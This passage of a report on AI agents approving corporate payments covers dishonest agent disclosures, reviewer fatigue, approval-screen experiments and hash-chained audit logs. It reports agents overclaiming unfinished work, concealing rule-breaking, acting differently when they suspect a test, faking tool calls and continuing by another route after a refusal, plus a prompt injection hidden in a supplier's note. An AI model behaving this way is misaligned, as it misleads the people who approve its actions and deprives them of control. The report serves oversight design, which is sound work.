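Adding one sentence to the instructions, which required the model to state whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, cut dishonest answers from 97 of the 688 (14.1%) to six (0.87%). This request probably worked better than OverclaimBench's because the model had to classify a single reply it had just received, whereas a coding agent had to account for a long piece of work.

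A company can also deal with the failure before it reaches the model. Software can check that a balance is a number, belongs to the right account and has a recent date, and replace any reply that fails these checks with an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues found that the same model gave none of the dishonest answers when it received an explicit error.

### What has changed in newer models

Anthropic's system cards report large improvements in honesty during 2026, though the results are mixed. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports from the June card that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 misled its reader in 40 of 100 OverclaimBench runs. These figures don't contradict each other, because the tests differ, but a company that had seen only the 4.6% figure would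 expect far too much of the agent's reports on a long review.

MASK, another test in the cards, measures whether pressure can get a model to assert something it believes is false. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model stayed honest in 95.4% of cases, up from 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. But it also reports that when Mythos Preview broke rules, researchers examining its internal workings regularly found signs of concealment, even where the written reasoning showed none. Reading an agent's reasoning is therefore an incomplete check, even on a model that lies less often.

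The July card for Claude Opus 5 was less encouraging. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but invented facts slightly more often. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added tests with impossible tasks, where the honest result is to report failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores so far on the company's main behavioural audit but acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

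In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that this model performed as well as or better than recent versions on most alignment measures. But both versions suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

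*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. An agent that reports its work more carefully when it suspects a test would score better in testing than its real reports in a treasury department would justify. A company should therefore check a sample of real disclosures as well as test cases.

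### What the developers' rules require

The leading developers' rules forbid nearly all of this. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should by default not mislead the user, either by stating something they know is untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An agent that knew about the supplier's new bank account and deliberately left it out would break this rule, as would one that invented a call-back.

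Anthropic's constitution lists, among the standards of a conscientious professional, honesty about what one did and didn't do, how confident one is, and any mistakes one made. If Claude can't complete a task as specified, it should say so rather than bypass a safeguard to finish. The constitution also says that Claude's written reasoning should reflect the real reasons for its behaviour and, in a line cheema quotes, that Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

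These rules describe what the developers are training for, but training can also reward false reports. Someone who grades only final reports may well prefer "I reviewed all 40 invoices" to "I reviewed 31 of 40", even if the agent reviewed only 31 in both cases. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results but did not test it. OpenAI has similarly explained false claims by o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025, by saying that graders had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful.

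OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with tasks that are merely tedious.

### Which fields the system should fill

The more reliable remedy is to ask the agent for less. If a fact already exists in another system, the software that builds the disclosure should take it from there, and the approver's screen should show the source of every entry:

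| Entry | Who or what supplies it | Label on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, payee and account | Payment system, from the outgoing order | "From order", with the order number |
| Cash balance | Bank connection | "From bank", with the time when the figure was true |
| Change of bank details | Change history of the supplier file | Date, and the person who made the change |
| Check results | Checking software | Pass, fail or not run, with the rule's version |
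| Call-back | The clerk who made the call | Clerk's name, with the entry in the call log |
| Approvers and their limits | Authorisation server | "From authorisation server" |
| Documents read | Software, from the tool records | "Agent opened 31 of 40" |
| Rationale | Agent | "Agent's statement, not verified" |
| Known gaps | Agent, with failed queries added by software | "Reported by agent" or "Found by software" |

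The software has to fetch these values itself. If the agent reads the balance and passes it to the form, the label "From bank" is wrong, and the approver will trust the figure more than she should. The agent must also be unable to change the tool records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of them.

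Labeling a source doesn't guarantee that it is right, as Citigroup's default price of −1 showed. When a source fails, the screen should leave the entry empty and mark it as missing.

Only the agent can explain why it proposes to pay an invoice on Tuesday instead of Friday. Software can check the facts it cites, such as whether the invoice offers a discount for early payment, but can't confirm that the discount was the agent's reason. The approver should therefore ask whether she would release the payment on the verified facts alone. If she would release it only because the agent's rationale is convincing, someone should check the rationale first.

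The agent is also the only source for some gaps, such as unusual wording in an invoice. If it lists no gaps, the screen should read "Agent reported none", because "None" would suggest that somebody had checked and found nothing. The agent's text also needs its own area of the screen, so that a sentence such as "the call-back check passed" isn't mistaken for a result from the checking software.

The same division applies to the outcome after the payment. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Smyth et al., 2026) studies "false success", a claim of completion that the final state of the system contradicts. The agent's tool records may correctly show that it sent the order, even though the bank rejected it a minute later. Confirmation that the payment went through should therefore come from the bank.

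### When a false account fits together

Suppose the company ignores this advice and lets the agent write the whole disclosure. A criminal posing as the supplier sends a letter with new bank details, and the agent copies them into the supplier file. The agent then writes in the disclosure that the account on the invoice matches the file, that the supplier announced the change in writing, and that a call confirmed it. Only the first statement is true. The second is an honest error, and the third is invented. Even a careful approver who compares the statements will find no contradiction, because they all depend on the letter or on the agent.

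Some made-up rates show how little such a comparison achieves. Suppose that 2% of disclosures contain a false claim about a call-back, and that a careful reader finds something inconsistent in 5% of the false accounts and 1% of the true ones. Among the disclosures that pass her reading, the share with a false claim is

(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 1.9%.

Her care has reduced the risk from 2% to 1.9%. Software could instead look up each claimed call in the phone system's log, which is useful because the agent didn't write it. If the software finds no match for 90% of the false claims and 1% of the true ones, only about 0.2% of the cases with a match will contain a false claim.

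Asking the agent to confirm its account adds little, as Apollo's simulated manager found. A second agent that reads only the disclosure has no more information than the approver. Detail doesn't make an account more trustworthy either, since a model can invent the time of a phone call as easily as the call itself.

The company needs outside confirmation only for the claims that would send money to the wrong person if they were false. For this invoice, those are the account number and the call-back.

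## Whether reviewers use what they are told

Even if the disclosure for the 180,000-euro payment is accurate and lists the changed account and the missing call-back first, it prevents the loss only if Ms Keller notices the warning, understands it and can hold the payment.

Automation bias and approval fatigue can both keep reviewers from using what they are told. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. It may lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem the system didn't flag. Approval fatigue comes from the volume of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias can affect even the first request of the day, before fatigue has built up. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

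### How often people approve agents' requests

The most detailed approval figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, they rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

An attentive user will approve 97% of requests if 97% are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attentiveness, researchers have to plant a request that users should refuse. Anthropic did this in a programming study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 937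 of the same commands (89%).

A person who approves commands by habit adds almost nothing to a good automatic check. The automatic reviewer would have stopped 937 commands, including all but six of those the testers stopped, so using both would have caught 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue probably explains part of the drop, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic was making automatic review the default when it published these results. The testers also had no real project to lose, so a treasurer with 180,000 euros at stake should do better than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes.

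Approvals are also weak evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Fifty approvals in a row for the same supplier are therefore a poor reason to give the agent a standing mandate.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do.

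### What reviewers catch in experiments

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated tasks, including a currency exchange and a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

In the currency task, the agent had to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. It could perform only one action per step, but its plan put both transactions into one step, so it missed one of them. None of the participants who couldn't edit the plan got the right result, yet 80–89% of them trusted the plan. Editing raised the success rate only to 10–13%.

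Most participants also trusted the flawed plan for the credit card payment. That trust was less misplaced, because the agent still completed the payment correctly in over 70% of cases when nobody edited the plan. Editing lowered the average quality of all three plans that had been correct at the start, and taking part in both stages increased participants' workload. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, so its error rates are out of date, but participants' trust in a plausible plan is more likely to apply to newer agents.

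*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information a reviewer needs. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine.

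Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
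| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Rearranging the facts seems to have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each of the two fuller screens.

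Even with the best screen, reviewers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also refused 14% of the legitimate ones. An approver who refused that share of 300 legitimate payments a day would hold up about 42 of them. She would probably become more lenient and miss more of the bad ones. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images, but 30% of those that appeared in 1%. Bad payments are rarer still in the expected-loss example, at 0.4%, or one in 250.

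Reviewers may not know that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, partly because they had run generic checks that couldn't reveal it. Comparing the invoice total with the order has the same limitation, because the totals can match even if the bank account belongs to a criminal instead of the supplier.

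### Accountants, confidence scores and explanations

None of these experiments used professional payment approvers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. The closest field evidence comes from Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. The firms used AI software that categorised transactions and gave a confidence score for its suggestions.

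*AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when the confidence score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions that the software had flagged as uncertain. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* says more cautiously that experienced accountants may have gained more from the software because they read the scores better. It also quotes a finding that accountants tended to follow the AI even when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions.

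The software still seems useful on average. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post, quotes a pilot experiment by Choi and Xie in which accountants randomly assigned to use AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. But unlike an accountant who miscategorises a transaction, an approver who ignores a low score on a new bank account may be unable to correct the mistake later.

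The wording of an AI system's uncertainty can change how people respond to it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects. A treasury agent that attached such a phrase to every payment would presumably lose this benefit, because the phrase would no longer distinguish one payment from another.

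*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance in maze tasks where they made a wrong answer easier to spot. Seeing the old and new account numbers side by side would help Ms Keller spot an error in the same way, but a reason such as avoiding a late fee would not.

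### A queue of 300 requests

Time limits what any disclosure can do. If Ms Keller receives 300 requests a day and spends 90 seconds on each, she needs

300 × 90 seconds = 27,000 seconds = 7.5 hours.

That is her whole working day, with no time to open an invoice or call a supplier. A second approver for every payment would need another 7.5 hours.

Suppose she catches 30% of wrong payments at this pace, but would catch 80% if she spent six minutes on each and opened the evidence. Software now releases 240 low-risk payments and sends her the other 60, which contain 90% of the errors. She spends six hours on them and catches

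0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

of all errors, more than twice as many as before. The remaining 90 minutes are enough to check a random sample of 15 payments that the software would have released. These rates are invented, but the comparison is fairly robust. Selecting payments beats reading all of them as long as the 60 contain more than 37.5% of the errors.

Selecting the right cases for human review saves a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. At 300 requests a day and six minutes per review, that difference is nearly three hours of work a day. One way to select cases is by the model's confidence in each field. According to *Learning from Accountants* (2026), PredictAP, an invoice-processing product, sends invoices to a person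 when the model's confidence in the vendor, property or ledger account is lowest. Invoices with recently changed bank accounts would still need a separate rule that always sends them to review.

### Testing the remedies

#### Fewer and better-chosen requests

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways to choose requests. 113 people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

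People who had to approve all eighteen actions blocked 59.6% of the seven bad ones. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to people, including all seven bad ones. This selection was close to ideal, yet people blocked only 53.9% of the bad actions. Selection cut the average time from 142 to 120 seconds but didn't make people better at judging the requests they saw. Eighteen actions may be too few for fatigue to matter, and selection should help most when reviewers are tired.

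A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Requests fell from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the bad actions. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision. They then approved 67% of the bad actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve everything. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan assigned some later participants directly to this group. Still, participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so a company can't judge its approval process by asking approvers whether they feel in control.

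When software can decide a case, blocking the action works better than asking about it. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring software without a reviewer. For one agent, blocking suspicious or unverifiable actions reduced the number of runs with an unsafe result from 52 to 6 out of 120, but the agent no longer completed four of 120 legitimate tasks.

#### Exceptions and differences first

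The comparison between the last two screens in the table above is the closest test of putting the important facts first. Both screens contained the same facts, but reviewers took about five seconds less per decision when the screen led with the consequence. The gain in accuracy was uncertain. For the supplier's invoice, the top line could read "This payment sends 180,000 euros to an account that nobody has confirmed".

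Showing reviewers how a payment differs from the usual ones follows the same idea, though none of these experiments tested it directly. A note such as "Same supplier and similar amount as the last 14 payments, but a different account" takes a few seconds to read and replaces a search through old invoices. This won't expose a criminal who has been receiving the payments for a year, because by then his account is the usual one.

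#### The reviewer's judgement first

An approver who sees "recommended: pay" before she has looked at the invoice may only look for reasons to agree. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs meant to prevent this, including one in which people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. With 199 participants, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least.

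If an initial judgement takes 40 seconds, it adds 40 minutes a day at 60 requests and more than three hours at 300. The approver needs the facts before she can judge, so the screen should initially hide only the agent's recommendation and its reasons.

#### Planted test errors

Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A company can do the same with a false payment request, provided the payment system cannot execute it and the approver learns that the request was false right after deciding. Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets afterwards, when they were rare.

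Three test requests a day take 18 minutes at six minutes each. Over 20 working days, the company gets 60 results. If approvers catch 45, the catch rate is 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rate as bad as the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tests need to vary, because approvers will soon learn to recognise a planted error that always involves a changed account.

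#### A required reason

Asking for a reason for every approval would take 100 minutes a day at 20 seconds each, and approvers would soon type "ok". Asking only for the 60 selected requests would take 20 minutes. The evidence that this would reduce errors is indirect. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found fewer automation errors among people who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but it did not test asking for written reasons. A question with a checkable answer, such as "Who confirmed this account, and on which number?", is probably better than "Why do you approve?".

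An initial judgement, planted errors and required reasons add 78 minutes to the six hours of review. That leaves only 12 minutes of the 7.5-hour day, so Ms Keller would have to give up most of the random sample of 15. She might reasonably keep the sample instead and ask for an initial judgement only on the largest payments.

#### A refusal that works

Reviewers need more choices than yes and no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let the user edit an action's details before approving it, or add comments. For payments, "hold until the supplier confirms" is probably the most useful extra choice. The system must also enforce the reviewer's choice. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

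### Does more disclosure improve control?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandatory disclosures routinely fail because people don't read them, don't understand them or can't use them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. The seller could still cite the agreement in a dispute.

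Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, make a similar objection to records of agents' actions. They argue that observability can become a substitute for accountability when it leaves users to check actions they can no longer stop. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only six clearly described where a person could intervene, and only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action. Companies may have unpublished controls, so the counts don't show how many systems lack these safeguards.

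A better screen can also give reviewers false reassurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. That is a risk to a company, because an approver may be more confident in a mistaken payment that is still recorded under her name.

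Supporters of disclosure can answer that these failures come from bad disclosures. *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007), a study for the US Federal Trade Commission, tested forms on 819 mortgage customers. Customers answered 61% of questions about a loan correctly with the existing forms and 80% with a redesigned one. Hossain and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since reviewers with more facts approved fewer unsafe requests.

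Layered views are the usual solution to long disclosures. The approver sees a few facts and can open the evidence behind each one, while the auditor gets the full record. Shi and DiFranzo support different views for different readers, as long as they all link to the same action and source record. Layering shortens what the approver sees first, but it doesn't ensure that they open the rest. If approvers open the second layer as rarely as shoppers open licence agreements, a missing call-back mentioned only there is effectively hidden. Any fact that could change the decision therefore belongs in the top layer.

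When Ms Keller has a queue of 300 requests and 90 seconds for each, the critics are right that a longer disclosure mostly gives the company more evidence to use against her. The supporters have the better case when she gets 60 requests, has time to make a call and can hold a payment without asking her manager. A company can test which case applies to it by planting the same errors in requests with short disclosures and in requests with full ones. If approvers catch 40 out of 100 errors with the short disclosure and 41 with the full one, the extra fields may still be useful to an auditor, but the company shouldn't count them as protection against a bad payment.

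## Keeping a record that can be trusted later

An auditor may ask about the 180,000-euro payment a year after Ms Keller approved it. By then she no longer remembers what was on her screen, and the supplier's new bank account looks as established as any other. The company can therefore answer only from the records it saved at the time of the payment.

### What to record

Ordinary logs of financial transactions usually capture only the execution, such as "payment executed", without linking it to anyone's approval. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a proposal to the IETF, give this as a reason to redesign them. For a material payment, the company should record these events:

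- *Proposal:* the order the agent drafted, and its stated reasons.
- *Data snapshot:* the values behind the proposal, with their sources and times.
- *Check results:* each rule, its version, the evidence and the result.
- *Hold or escalation:* why the software stopped the payment, and whom it asked.
- *Display:* exactly what each approver saw.
- *Decision:* who approved, refused or overrode, and when.
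- *Execution:* the order as the payment system sent it.
- *Outcome:* the bank's response.
- *Correction:* any later change, as a new entry beside the original.

The snapshot has to contain the values themselves, because the supplier file may have changed by the time somebody follows a link to it.

Every entry carries the same identifier, which the software assigns when the agent first proposes to pay the invoice. If the agent cancels its order and drafts another, the new order keeps that identifier. The company should also put it in the reference field of the bank transfer so that it appears on the bank statement.

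In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, each participant writes its own records, and such an identifier links them. In treasury, the approval software records what Ms Keller saw and decided, the agent's software records its tool calls, and the bank records the transfer, so no single system controls the whole record of the payment.

### The payment as a completed record

The record for the 180,000-euro invoice, with the invented identifier P-4821, might look like this. The last column shows whether a system, the agent or a person supplied each entry.

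| Time | Event | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:02 | Proposal | Instant transfer of 180,000 euros to the supplier's new account at 15:00 | System: payment system, from the draft order |
| Tuesday 14:02 | Stated reasons | "Goods received; amount matches the order" | Agent, not verified |
| Tuesday 14:02 | Known gaps | "Nobody has confirmed the new account with the supplier" | Agent |
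| Tuesday 14:02 | Data snapshot | Balance of 260,000 euros, true on Monday at 17:00; old and new account numbers; account changed six days ago | System: bank connection and supplier file |
| Tuesday 14:05 | Check results | Two approvers (version 7): fail. Call-back (version 4): fail. Sanctions (version 2): pass. Minimum balance (version 3): not run | System: checking software |
| Tuesday 14:05 | Hold | No call-back on record | System: checking software |
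| Wednesday 10:20 | Call-back | Supplier confirmed the new account, on the number on file since 2023 | Person: clerk. System: phone log, for the time and number |
| Wednesday 10:25 | Check result | Call-back: pass | System: checking software |
| Wednesday 10:30 | New data and check | Live balance of 262,000 euros. Minimum balance: pass | System: bank connection and checking software |
| Wednesday 10:52 | Display | Screen shown to Ms Keller, saved as image and text; she opened the phone log entry | System: approval software |
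| Wednesday 11:00 | Decision | Ms Keller approves | Person, through the authorisation server |
| Wednesday 11:36 | Display | Screen shown to Mr Novak, saved as image and text | System: approval software |
| Wednesday 11:40 | Decision | Mr Novak approves | Person, through the authorisation server |
| Wednesday 11:41 | Execution | All checks pass at release; order sent on the approved terms | System: payment system |
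| Wednesday 11:41 | Outcome | Transfer settled | System: bank |
| Thursday 09:15 | Correction | 10-euro fee moved from supplier costs to bank charges; the agent's first ledger entry kept | Person: accountant |

The agent supplied only its reasons and the gap it had noticed, so an auditor knows which entries depend on the agent's own account. Tuesday's failed checks also stay in the record after the call-back passes on Wednesday.

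### The screen the approver saw

If a company saves only the data behind the screen and rebuilds the screen when an auditor asks for it, the result may differ from what Ms Keller saw, because the layout may have changed and the rebuilt screen may draw on current data. A year later, it could show the supplier's account as twelve months old and omit the warning she saw.

The layout of a disclosure can matter as much as its data. When the Citigroup trader entered the wrong order in 2022, the software displayed 711 warnings, but 693 of them were out of sight until the trader scrolled down. A log entry giving the number of warnings would have been accurate, but only the screen itself shows how many the trader could see without scrolling.

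The software should save an image of the screen the approver saw, a searchable copy of its text, and a record of which further details the approver opened. These records take up too little storage to justify leaving them out. Sixty requests a day, each shown to two approvers, produce 30,000 screens in a year of 250 working days. At half a megabyte each, they take up 15 gigabytes.

### Reasons written afterwards

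Suppose that in March an auditor asks the agent why it proposed this payment the previous October. The model has no memory of the decision beyond what the software saved, and the company may have replaced the model since. The current model reads the record and writes a reason that fits it. That reason may be correct, but it is evidence only of what a model could infer in March. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may take an action and also produce the explanation and confidence statement used to justify it.

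The reason the agent gave in October may not have been its real one either, but it shows what the approvers were told, and nobody wrote it to fit a later investigation. People also revise their reasons afterwards. If Ms Keller enters her reason after a loss, the software should save it as a new entry with its own date, and an auditor should give it less weight than one she wrote before approving.

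*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft log format, requires every entry to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. If the software records a refusal only afterwards, nobody can tell whether the policy check stopped anything. For high-risk AI systems, the draft also requires an entry before any action that changes another system.

A company can enforce this by having the payment system refuse any order that has no saved record. If the software crashes between saving the record and sending the order, the record shows an approval but no outcome. Someone then has to ask the bank what happened, which is inconvenient but better than having a payment with no record.

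### How a hash chain reveals a change

Someone with access to the database could still change Tuesday's failed check to a pass in the record. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, like the code that reveals an altered checkout in AP2. The same text always produces the same fingerprint. With SHA-256, the function most of these drafts use, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same fingerprint.

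Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, specifies the calculation for each entry:

1. Hash the entry's content.
2. Join the result to the previous entry's fingerprint, the time of the action and the agent's identifier.
3. Hash the joined text. The result is this entry's fingerprint.

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a string of zeros. Leaving out the time and the identifier, the rule for entry *n* is

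*F*ₙ = H(H(*content*ₙ), *F*ₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and *F* the fingerprint. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry before it.

In this variant of the example, the clerk called the number printed on the invoice, and a criminal answered. The fingerprints below are invented and have four characters instead of the 64 in a real one.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
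|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment held: no call-back on record | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Clerk called the number on the invoice; account confirmed | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Two approvals; payment sent | b940 | 2fd6 |

After the loss, the clerk wants entry 2 to read "called the number on file since 2023". If he changes only the text, an auditor who recalculates the fingerprint gets 51aa, while the entry still shows b940. If he replaces b940 with 51aa, entry 2's fingerprint matches its text, but entry 3 still shows b940 as the previous fingerprint. He then has to change that value in entry 3, which changes entry 3's fingerprint from 2fd6 to e803.

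Now all three entries match again, and the auditor finds nothing wrong. The clerk had to rewrite every entry after the change, but software can do that for a million entries in seconds. The chain therefore protects against someone who can edit only single entries, but not against anyone who controls the whole log. In most companies, that group includes the people with the most to hide after a bad payment.

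### Checkpoints held by someone else

The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest fingerprint that an outside party keeps. Suppose the company sends its audit firm the latest fingerprint every evening, and Wednesday's is 2fd6. When the auditor later recalculates the rewritten chain up to entry 3, she gets e803 instead of 2fd6, so she knows that someone changed the log after Wednesday evening. Zhao points out that without a checkpoint, a chain that verifies may still have been rewritten.

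The checkpoint also reveals a deletion at the end of the chain. If someone removes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, but neither has the checkpoint's fingerprint, 2fd6.

Changes made before the next checkpoint go undetected. If checkpoints happen every evening, the clerk has until Wednesday evening to rewrite Wednesday's entries. For large payments, the company could obtain a checkpoint after the last approval and release the money only once it has a receipt. Sharif's format also has an optional field for a time stamp from an outside authority, which helps because the company can set its own clock to any time.

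Emirdag requires an independent custodian to hold the record, meaning one with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. A copy in the finance director's inbox would not meet this requirement.

#### Signatures, Merkle trees and append-only storage

A digital signature shows which system sealed an entry. But anyone who holds that system's private key can also sign a rewritten chain, so the agent should never hold the key, and a signature doesn't replace a checkpoint.

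A Merkle tree makes it quicker to check one entry among many. In a plain chain, an auditor needs the fingerprints of all the entries between the one she is checking and the next checkpoint. To build a Merkle tree, the software hashes the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint, the root, covers every entry. With eight entries, she can connect entry 3 to the root using three other fingerprints: those of entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. With a million entries, she needs 20. The company can therefore prove that one payment was in the log without showing her the others.

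Even with checkpoints, a company could keep two different logs, one for its auditor and one for its insurer, and both would pass verification. The auditor and the insurer could discover this only by comparing their checkpoints. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore recommend a transparency log, an outside service that gives a receipt for each record and has to show every reader the same history.

Append-only storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file for a fixed period, so it stops some tampering rather than only revealing it. An administrator might still copy the files to a new system, alter them there and present that system as the original, so the company also needs checkpoints.

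### A sealed record can still be false

These methods can't ensure that an entry is true when the software writes it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a programming agent's harness, the software that calls tools for the model and records what happens. They gave the harness a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify the log as it ran. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

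Records can also lose content unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the records of 19 of 28 runs were missing calls the model had made. They found the gaps only because separate software had also logged the traffic. A treasury agent with the same flaw could try to send three payments and leave a record of only one.

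The agent software a company buys may not keep a record that can be trusted later. Dai and colleagues checked 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. Three kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it. The study used a language model to assess each framework from its source code. A second model from another vendor gave the same result for 15 frameworks and partial credit for the other.

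### Current standards for agent logs

AIMS, the IETF's draft standard for agent identity, requires tamper-evident audit records. According to its July text, published by the IETF (2026), each audit event must include at least:

1. the agent's authenticated identifier;
2. the person or system it acts for, if any;
3. the tool or resource it uses;
4. the action requested and the authorisation decision;
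5. the time and an identifier that links related records;
6. any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
7. any later withdrawal of access, with its cause.

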